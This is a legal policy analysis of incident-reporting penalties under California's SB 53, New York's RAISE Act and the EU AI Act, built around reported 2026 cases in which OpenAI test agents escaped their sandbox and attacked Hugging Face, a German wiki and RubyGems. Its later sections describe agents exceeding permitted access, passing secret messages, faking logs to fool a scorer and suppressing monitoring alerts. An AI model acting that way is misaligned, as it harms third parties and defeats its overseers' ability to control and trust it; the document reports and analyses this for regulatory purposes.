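Under the July draft, the Attorney General would have both received incident reports and sued over late ones. The final law sends the reports to Cal OES instead and leaves the lawsuits to the Attorney General. This split may be preferable because Cal OES handles emergencies and so can act on a warning, and because companies may be more candid with an agency that can't penalise them.

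The disadvantage is that evidence of lateness may stay at Cal OES. The agency must review every incident report from a developer. It may share reports with other parts of the state government, but the law does not require it to refer late ones to the Attorney General. Suppose a report arrives on 1 August about an incident on 20 June. Staff can see that 42 days have passed, but they can't tell from the form when the developer discovered the incident. Someone would have to find the gap suspicious and contact the Attorney General's office.

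A missing report is even harder to notice. Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, so the agency might hear from a victim when the developer has reported nothing. The law allows Cal OES to review public reports but does not require it to. Employees can report concerns directly to the Attorney General, with some legal protection.

Journalists and researchers can't do much of this checking because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report containing only anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. That report could show that companies have reported very few incidents, but not which company failed to report one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing the law, lists sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things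 California still needs to secure.

The Attorney General can investigate without a referral. In late September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for evidence, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office also said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. It can use a subpoena to obtain internal messages and logs that show when a company discovered an incident, but it first needs a reason to request them.

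### The Midas Project's allegation

The most detailed public allegation under SB 53 so far concerns missing risk assessments. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the allegation covers a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

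OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, names four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Models can fall into tiers of increasing danger, from one to three. According to Forlini, OpenAI published no tier for any of the three models, and the models' safety documents had no sections on the four categories. OpenAI did publish assessments under a separate internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that this policy does not cover loss of control.

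OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices meet particular legal requirements.

The allegation is plausible, but the framework's wording gives OpenAI some defences. Forlini reports that OpenAI promised to assign every new model a tier in each category, but the framework commits the company to estimating risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". The framework defines no tiers for harmful manipulation and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It also does not expressly promise to publish the tier that a model reaches.

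OpenAI's position on loss of control is weaker. In its framework, OpenAI commits to publishing details of its risk assessments when it launches a model and states that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss of control. SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their frameworks, including the results. If OpenAI assessed these models for loss of control, it should have published a summary; otherwise, it would need to explain why its own policy allowed it to skip the assessment.

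If each release counts as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have responded publicly to the allegation. Two weeks after it was made, he said that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was speaking generally (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February 2026 about GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. OpenAI replied that the group had misread its safety policy but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The developer writes the policy that the state enforces, so vague wording makes a violation harder to prove. Under the abandoned audits, auditors would have had to identify any passage too unclear for them to judge whether the company had complied.

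Both complaints concerned documents that OpenAI has to publish, so outsiders could make them. The Midas Project could not have checked in the same way whether OpenAI sent Cal OES an incident report on time.

### Proposals to amend the law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

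On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

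A duty to monitor would make late reporting easier to penalise. A company that doesn't monitor its models may never discover an incident, so the 15-day reporting period may never start. Failing to monitor is currently a violation only if the company's own framework promises monitoring. OpenAI's proposal would make it a violation regardless of what the framework says.

Critics saw a commercial motive in the request. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports one expert's view that the new rules could protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Large companies can more easily afford such safeguards. As both outlets describe them, OpenAI's requested changes would not alter the $1 million cap or resolve the uncertainty about how violations are counted.

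The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and the changes do not appear to have passed. On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package of AI bills. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the package would temporarily ban work on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and ensure companies have emergency shutdown plans. None of these stated aims concerns penalties for late reports.

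The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not section 22757.15.

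## New York: penalties that rise with repeat violations

In New York, from 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer that reports a critical safety incident late or not at all can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one. The RAISE Act does not define "subsequent", but several late reports in one lawsuit could probably trigger the higher cap. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The Department of Financial Services (DFS) can charge a company $1,000 a day without going to court, but only for registration failures, not for late incident reports.

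### What the Attorney General can ask for

Section 1427 of the Act, as published by the New York State Senate, closely follows California's penalty provision. Both cover the same four kinds of failure, leave severity undefined and do not mention intent or negligence. New York's general rule gives the state three years to sue for a statutory penalty, compared with one year in California.

Under the section, a developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm in an incident. That would rarely excuse a late report, because the developer has to report the incident no matter who caused it.

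The original bill would also have let the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Section 1427 now provides only for monetary penalties, so the Attorney General, as in California, would probably need another law to force a company to file an overdue report. That law might be section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which covers repeated illegality in business. The RAISE Act preserves remedies under existing law, but nobody has tested whether section 63(12) covers late AI reports.

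### The cut from $10 million and $30 million

The Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalty caps of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment cut both caps by 90 percent, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

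Hochul had wanted a larger cut. Her opening proposal copied California's law almost word for word, according to City & State (2025), a New York political magazine. It capped the penalty for any violation at $1 million, The American Prospect reported. The legislators therefore negotiated the cap for subsequent violations back up to $3 million. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from the bill's sponsors, correctly presents this as an increase over California's penalty, but it is a tenth of what their own bill had allowed.

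Hochul's public explanation concerned the duties more than the penalties. She wrote in her approval message that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). That lack of specificity is also a reasonable argument for lower penalties, since a $30 million cap is harder to defend if a company cannot tell what the law requires. But the amendment also made the duties more specific, which weakens the case for cutting the penalties so much.

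In May 2025, a group of trade associations objected that an earlier draft tied fines to a company's spending on computing power and its number of employees. They argued that this would penalise companies for the resources they invest (R Street Institute, *Multi association letter RAISE Act*, 2025). WSHU (2025), a public radio station, reported that Leading the Future, a political group with $100 million in pledges from technology investors and executives, ran an advertisement warning of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. That concern supports matching California's penalties, but it equally supports California raising its penalties to match New York's.

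State lawmakers blamed pressure from technology companies for Governor Hochul's rewrite, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame big tech pressure*. The American Prospect notes that the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. The timing does not show that the fundraisers affected the penalties. Companies did not get everything they wanted. Berman and Oberfield describe strong efforts to extend the reporting deadline to 15 days, as in California, but it stayed at 72 hours. They call the remaining penalties "modest".

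### What counts as a subsequent violation

Suppose a developer with no earlier violations reports ten critical safety incidents late, and the Attorney General sues over all ten in one case. If each incident counts as one violation, the maximum penalty depends on what "subsequent" means.

| Meaning of "subsequent" | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation after the first | $1 million + 9 × $3 million | $28 million |
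| Only a violation after a court has already found one | 10 × $1 million | $10 million |

The wording supports the higher figure. Section 1427 refers only to "a first violation" and "subsequent" ones, and it would be odd to call the tenth late report a first violation. It also allows up to $3 million "per subsequent violation" in a single civil action, which suggests that one action can cover several such violations.

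The developer would answer that the higher cap is meant for companies that have ignored a warning, and that a company facing its first lawsuit has not been warned. Courts also tend to read unclear penalty provisions in the defendant's favour. The sponsors' press release refers to "repeat violations", which fits either reading. The Attorney General seems to have the better argument, but with $18 million at stake, a developer would have reason to contest it.

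The order of the violations could also matter. If one late report breaks both the reporting rule and the developer's own framework, both violations happen at the same time, so neither seems to be "subsequent".

The section does not require the violations to be of the same kind, and it sets no time limit after which an earlier violation stops counting. A company that was late publishing its safety framework in 2027 could therefore face a penalty of up to $3 million for a late incident report in 2031, at least if a court had penalised it for the earlier violation.

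If each day of delay counted as a separate violation, one report filed 30 days late would carry a maximum penalty of $88 million. This reading is even harder to defend in New York than in California, because the RAISE Act expressly sets a daily charge for a different failure.

### The $1,000 daily charge

The daily charge appears in section 1428, which covers the disclosure statements that large frontier developers must file. According to the New York State Senate's text, the DFS office may charge $1,000 for each day a company fails to file the statement or correct false information in it. The office must first give the company notice and hold a hearing, but it does not need to sue. The charge does not apply to incident reports or the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

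| Failure | Who can act | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing incident report | Attorney General, by suing | $1 million, or $3 million if subsequent |
| Late or missing internal-use risk summary | Attorney General, by suing | $1 million, or $3 million if subsequent |
| Missing disclosure statement, or false information in one | DFS office, after a hearing | $1,000 a day |

At this rate, a developer would owe $1 million only after 1,000 days unregistered. But the charge is "in addition to any other penalty" under the Act, and section 1427, which penalises missing documents, arguably covers disclosure statements. The Attorney General could therefore try to sue an unregistered developer for up to $1 million as well.

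A missing registration is also much easier to notice than a missing incident report. The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so anyone can check whether a well-known company is on it. A company must renew its statement every two years, and sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

### The role of DFS

The DFS office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). In September 2026, Hochul named its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a former compliance chief at an AI security company (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. Large developers fund it through fees, which DFS divides among them, and the office can recover unpaid fees in the same kind of proceeding as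 for the daily charge.

DFS has more influence over late-report cases than Cal OES has in California, even though neither can impose the main penalty. One reason is that the Act requires the office to consider passing incident reports and risk summaries to the Attorney General "as appropriate", though DFS can decide against it. The Act suggests factors to weigh, including a company's legal obligations, which would cover a missed deadline.

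DFS can also write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California gave its own agency no comparably broad power. The RAISE Act lets the DFS office consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. DFS could require companies to state when they first learned the relevant facts and to keep the records that prove it. That would make lateness easier to prove, and a false date could also be a violation if it made the report non-compliant.

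As of early December 2026, DFS did not appear to have adopted any rules under the Act. The Act's duties, including the 72-hour deadline, apply from 1 January 2027 with or without DFS rules. The amendment set that date, replacing the original start date of 90 days after signing.

On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it, and hiring was under way, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

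### A proposed second RAISE Act

At the end of October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the original law, and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0. It would require companies to report within 72 hours any significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The current law has no such deadline unless the finding also qualifies as a critical safety incident.

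The proposal would bring back part of what Hochul removed. The original Act required companies to report incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of harm, whereas her rewrite generally required reports only after harm had occurred, as Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* explains. The new bill would also let the Attorney General seek court orders to halt dangerous activities.

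It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, whatever their revenue. This could include well-funded companies that have not yet released a product and may earn too little for the current penalties to apply.

### Reporting in more than one state

The RAISE Act's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so a report to California does not count as a report to New York. If a developer determines on 1 June that a critical safety incident has occurred and reports it to both states on 10 June, it meets California's 15-day deadline but misses New York's by about six days. If it waited until July to report, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million in each state for a first violation.

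A third state law on frontier AI, Illinois's Senate Bill 315, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### Federal efforts to override state laws

The main threat to these penalties comes from the federal government. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. In a later policy framework, the White House asked for federal law to override state rules on AI development. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws prime targets.

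Neither document cancels a state penalty. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and Berman and Oberfield consider the legal basis for lawsuits against the states an open question. After the Justice Department set up the task force, the consulting firm ML Strategies found no public sign that the task force had yet acted against a state law. In September 2026 the White House still criticised a "patchwork" of state laws, Spangler reports, while Hochul's office promised to use "every tool at her disposal". Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding the states. In November, Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode AI still cited the lack of a federal AI policy as a reason for states to act, according to StateScoop.

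New York's law may be slightly easier to defend than California's. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, whereas California's has no such express limit, as Morrison Foerster observes. In practice the limit excludes few models, since most large developers have customers in New York. The Act also provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, so a successful challenge to the safety framework requirements might leave the incident deadline and its penalty in place.

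If a developer stopped reporting because it expected the law to be overturned, and the law survived, the state could still sue over the missed reports. If a court suspended the law and a higher court later restored it, the state and the developer would probably argue over whether the state could penalise the developer for missing reports that were due in between.

A federal reporting rule could also replace New York's deadline without ending its penalties. The RAISE Act lets DFS designate a federal standard that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then follow that standard instead, as long as it sends DFS copies of its reports. If the developer misses the federal deadline, it still violates the New York law.

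## The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Cal OES said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. If so, OpenAI did not have to report it to the state and could not be penalized for reporting late. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack under two older, more general laws. He can seek penalties of at most $2,500 per violation, far below the $1 million maximum under SB 53, but a court could also order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

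### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined the models to an isolated environment. They got out, and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. The main events were:

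- In May, OpenAI detected irregular activity, as it later acknowledged, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.
- In June and early July, agents in the test gained unauthorised access to the internet. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of this for weeks.
- On 11 July, a Saturday, the agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped it.
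- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said it had told law enforcement. It still did not know who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.
- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.
- On 5 August, OpenAI presented a timeline at Black Hat, a security conference.
- On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two outside research groups published their own analysis.

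The list has no date for when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. The Attorney General writes in the complaint that OpenAI "claims" it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a slightly different account, based on the Black Hat talk. In that account, OpenAI knew something was wrong and investigated internally before it contacted Hugging Face. It then asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

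The difference would affect when a reporting deadline fell. OpenAI knew by 21 July at the latest, so if SB 53 had covered the attack, the 15-day reporting period would have ended no later than 5 August. The state could have argued for an earlier date, based on the internal investigation or even the signs in May and June. But California's deadline runs from discovery, and it is hard to call a warning sign that nobody understood a discovery. New York's wording would have made the earlier dates easier to argue for.

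Some basic facts took longer to establish than a short deadline would allow. As of 24 July, neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) explains that Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and later corrected the attack's duration. An early report to a regulator would have had similar gaps, which California lets companies fill in later.

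OpenAI did report the attack to the European Commission. According to KQED, a spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies.

### Why Cal OES saw no duty to report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His conclusion is easy to defend for three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

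| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No known harm on this scale |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
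| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Loss of control occurred, but it is not reportable without an injury. The property damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. Nvidia bought Hugging Face for about $13 billion in September, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026).

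The deception clause is harder to dismiss because it requires no actual harm. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to this clause, and it covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED probably read the exclusion too broadly when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. It wanted the models to attack practice targets inside the isolated environment, and there is no sign that it wanted them to escape or mislead its staff.

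OpenAI would have a better argument that the agents were trying to deceive the test's scoring program rather than the company. Mission Local reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, writes in a summary of their findings that the agents tried to tamper with logs to trick the program that scored the test (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Cheating a scoring program is not obviously the same as subverting a developer's "controls or monitoring", although a company that uses its logs for both scoring and monitoring would struggle to separate the two.

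The state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out. But the agents were looking for test answers, and getting from that to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage requires several further assumptions.

Snow also spoke 16 days before the detailed reports came out. A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the law's narrow scope to Mission Local, but the agency does not appear to have publicly analyzed the deception clause in light of those reports. Cal OES's view would not bind a court, but an Attorney General who sought a penalty for a missing report would have to explain why OpenAI should have sent one when the agency that receives such reports thought it unnecessary.

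A later disclosure by OpenAI may fit the deception clause better. In early October, the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents were doing ordinary work at the time, the exclusion for tests would not apply. Boone does not give enough detail to establish whether the behaviour was deceptive or showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI reported the behaviour to Cal OES.

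### The dispute over the threshold

The state does not regard the result as a failure of the law. The Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law does not aim to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable. A sensible argument for this limit is that AI companies face phishing and stolen passwords like any other large business, and a large number of reports about them could make it harder to notice the few that concern a dangerous model.

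But in the Hugging Face case, the developer's own models carried out the attack. The Legislature could require developers to report such attacks without requiring them to report every stolen password. OpenAI has told the Attorney General that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and an emergency agency could probably handle that many short reports.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, sounded more satisfied with the law in July than in September. Soon after the attack became public, he told KQED that the law was "meaningful and impactful", though he did not consider the work finished. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack because it could apply in several ways. Governor Gavin Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

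Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, puts more weight on prevention. He argues that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and require companies to take measures against losses of control. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he did not regret opposing the bill and that the federal government should regulate AI instead.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because few events are reportable and the reports are secret, the public can't tell whether a company has nothing to report or is hiding something.

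New York uses the same definition, so a similar attack there in 2027 would raise the same doubt.

### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI let two outside groups examine the attack: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

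The investigators studied what the agents did. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed them. According to Mission Local, this left out whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew and when. Calvin praised the report but said that what OpenAI knew and when remained an open question.

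The dates in scope had a similar effect. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the groups to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their report gives a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the irregular activity in May or the days after 13 July when OpenAI worked out that it was responsible. An investigator would examine those times to decide when OpenAI discovered the incident.

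OpenAI's technical report covers the time before and after the attack, so the public account of what the company knew in those periods comes largely from OpenAI, though that does not make it false. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but those conclusions are about a narrower question.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

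On 16 November, two months after announcing a formal investigation, Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

Bonta makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, which in California law can include obstructing a whole community's free use of property. A polluting factory is a traditional example. Bonta argues that OpenAI's agents obstructed the use of the systems they broke into, and that the company's testing endangers anyone with a device connected to the internet. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint mentions power grids, hospital systems and banks among the possible targets. The claim is fairly strong for the attacks that happened but more speculative for power grids.

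The second claim is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists these grounds:

- The public nuisance is itself unfair competition.
- OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its models, and its agents used deception to enter other companies' systems.
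- OpenAI unfairly developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk.

The list does not include a breach of SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a practice can be "unlawful" because it breaks another statute, so Bonta could have tried to base part of the case on SB 53. The statement by Cal OES would have complicated a claim about a missing incident report, but it would have been less of an obstacle to other claims. Bonta accuses OpenAI of making misleading statements about safety and of breaking its own internal policies. SB 53 penalises misleading statements only if they concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the company's safety framework, and it penalises breaches of internal policy only if they breach that framework. Perhaps Bonta preferred laws that do not require him to prove a link to catastrophic risk.

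The complaint also cites more than 80 losses of control. Bonta told reporters that the incidents involved "loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites", according to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot. The state learned the number from an investigation that followed a public scandal. Without the details, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether any of the incidents met the definition in SB 53.

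Bonta says OpenAI refused to supply those details. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The European Commission could fine a provider for an incomplete answer alone, but SB 53 has no equivalent penalty.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. His statement, as Boone reports it, does not address the allegation that OpenAI withheld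 details of the 80 incidents. The independent report offers his defense limited support because the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

### What the general laws can do

Under the Unfair Competition Law, each defendant can face a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. As with SB 53, the total depends on how a court counts violations. The table shows two possibilities for the two OpenAI defendants. The number of misled users is invented for illustration.

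| What counts as a violation | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 80 losses of control | 80 × 2 × $2,500 | $400,000 |
| Each of 1 million Californians misled about safety | 1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 | $5 billion |

If SB 53 had required a report on each of the 80 incidents and OpenAI had sent none, the maximum penalty under that law would have been $80 million, or 200 times the first figure of $400,000. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can be larger when a company has misled many people, because each person may count as a separate violation. Even then, a court would be unlikely to impose a penalty near $5 billion.

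Bonta is also asking for remedies that SB 53 does not provide. He wants an injunction against the practices he considers unfair and an order requiring OpenAI to end the nuisance. He wants OpenAI to repay money gained through unfair competition, surrender the profits and cover legal fees. Although Vinyas calls the orders "somewhat underspecified", they may matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. The profits would be difficult to calculate because an internal test does not earn money directly.

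These laws are a poor substitute for a reporting deadline. To penalize a late report, the state has to prove that a report was due and came late. Bonta instead has to persuade a court that testing AI models can be a public nuisance, or that OpenAI's conduct was unfair or deceptive, which could take years. A victory would also punish OpenAI for how it tested its models and what it told the public about them, rather than for waiting ten days to say that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

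Some lawsuits by other states come closer to penalizing OpenAI for failing to disclose incidents. At least eight states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users, and Florida and Texas have brought their own cases. Vinyas explains that in most of these suits, the states argue that OpenAI deceived its customers by hiding the incidents with rogue agents. Some of the states also ask the court to make OpenAI disclose future incidents. If a court agreed, OpenAI's duty to report would come from a court order instead of SB 53 and could cover attacks in which nobody was hurt.

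## The German wiki and RubyGems incidents and the EU's first inquiries

OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In two earlier incidents, its agents took over a German-language wiki and targeted RubyGems, a software registry. Those incidents became public only when outside researchers described them in September. The Commission then said it had no formal report on RubyGems, and news outlets disagree about whether OpenAI had reported the wiki incident. The Commission has since formally questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has not publicly accused either company of reporting late. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models that a company is still testing.

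### How the three incidents came to light

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed it of their incidents before the public knew, according to an anonymous online article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. A private warning is not necessarily a formal report, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI did report this attack to the AI Office.

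The wiki incident began in May. OpenAI's agents had permission to read DSEwiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit, but not to post on it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). They got around the restriction and left about 18,000 messages. *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP story published by Deccan Chronicle, reports that the agents swapped answers to test questions and shared tricks for escaping their restrictions.

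Researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites an earlier Reuters report that the company's leaders knew about the incident for weeks before OpenAI said anything publicly. How the leaders found out is unclear, since The Next Web credits outside researchers, not OpenAI, with the discovery.

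A week later, on 11 September, independent security researchers disclosed the RubyGems incident. RubyGems distributes software packages that programmers build into their own products, so a successful attack on it could spread to many other programs. The researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not sent a formal incident report.

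| Incident | When it happened | Who made it public | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes |
| German wiki | From May 2026, for about two months | Outside researchers, on 4 September | Disputed |
| RubyGems | May 2026 | Outside researchers, on 11 September | None as of 18 September |

### Did OpenAI report the wiki incident?

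On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Reuters, AFP and the Belgian agency Belga all presented this as a report about the wiki, but on 18 September, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

Regnier's quoted words are consistent with both versions. When reporters asked about the wiki, he replied, "We have indeed received an incident report", according to Deccan Chronicle. In that quote, he does not name the incident, and OpenAI had certainly filed a report about Hugging Face. Euractiv supports its claim that OpenAI had not reported the wiki by linking to its own earlier article on the Commission's warning about incident reports. Regnier gave that warning around the same time, so the two versions may be different readings of the same remarks.

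The three news agencies all relied on the same spokesperson, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, it seems somewhat more likely that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident, because he was answering questions about it. Neither Reuters nor Euractiv appears to have corrected its account, and the Commission does not appear to have clarified Regnier's answer.

Whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident affects how its reporting practice looks. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a consultant's analysis, assumes that it did and concludes that the company went further than the law clearly required. Euractiv assumes that it did not and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, since Hugging Face, the only incident Euractiv lists as reported, also seems to be the most serious.

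### Did the law require a report?

OpenAI may have complied with the AI Act even if it did not report the wiki incident. Hennis compares the incident with the Act's definition of a serious incident and finds no clear match. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account points to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Thousands of unwanted messages on a little-used wiki are also hard to call serious harm to property.

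A company has some reason to report a doubtful case anyway. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and act legal notes that the Commission takes the same position. In November 2025 the Commission also published a template for reports by providers of the most capable models, so companies know what to include. But reporting still reveals a failure that the regulator might never have discovered, so the assurance removes only part of the incentive to stay silent.

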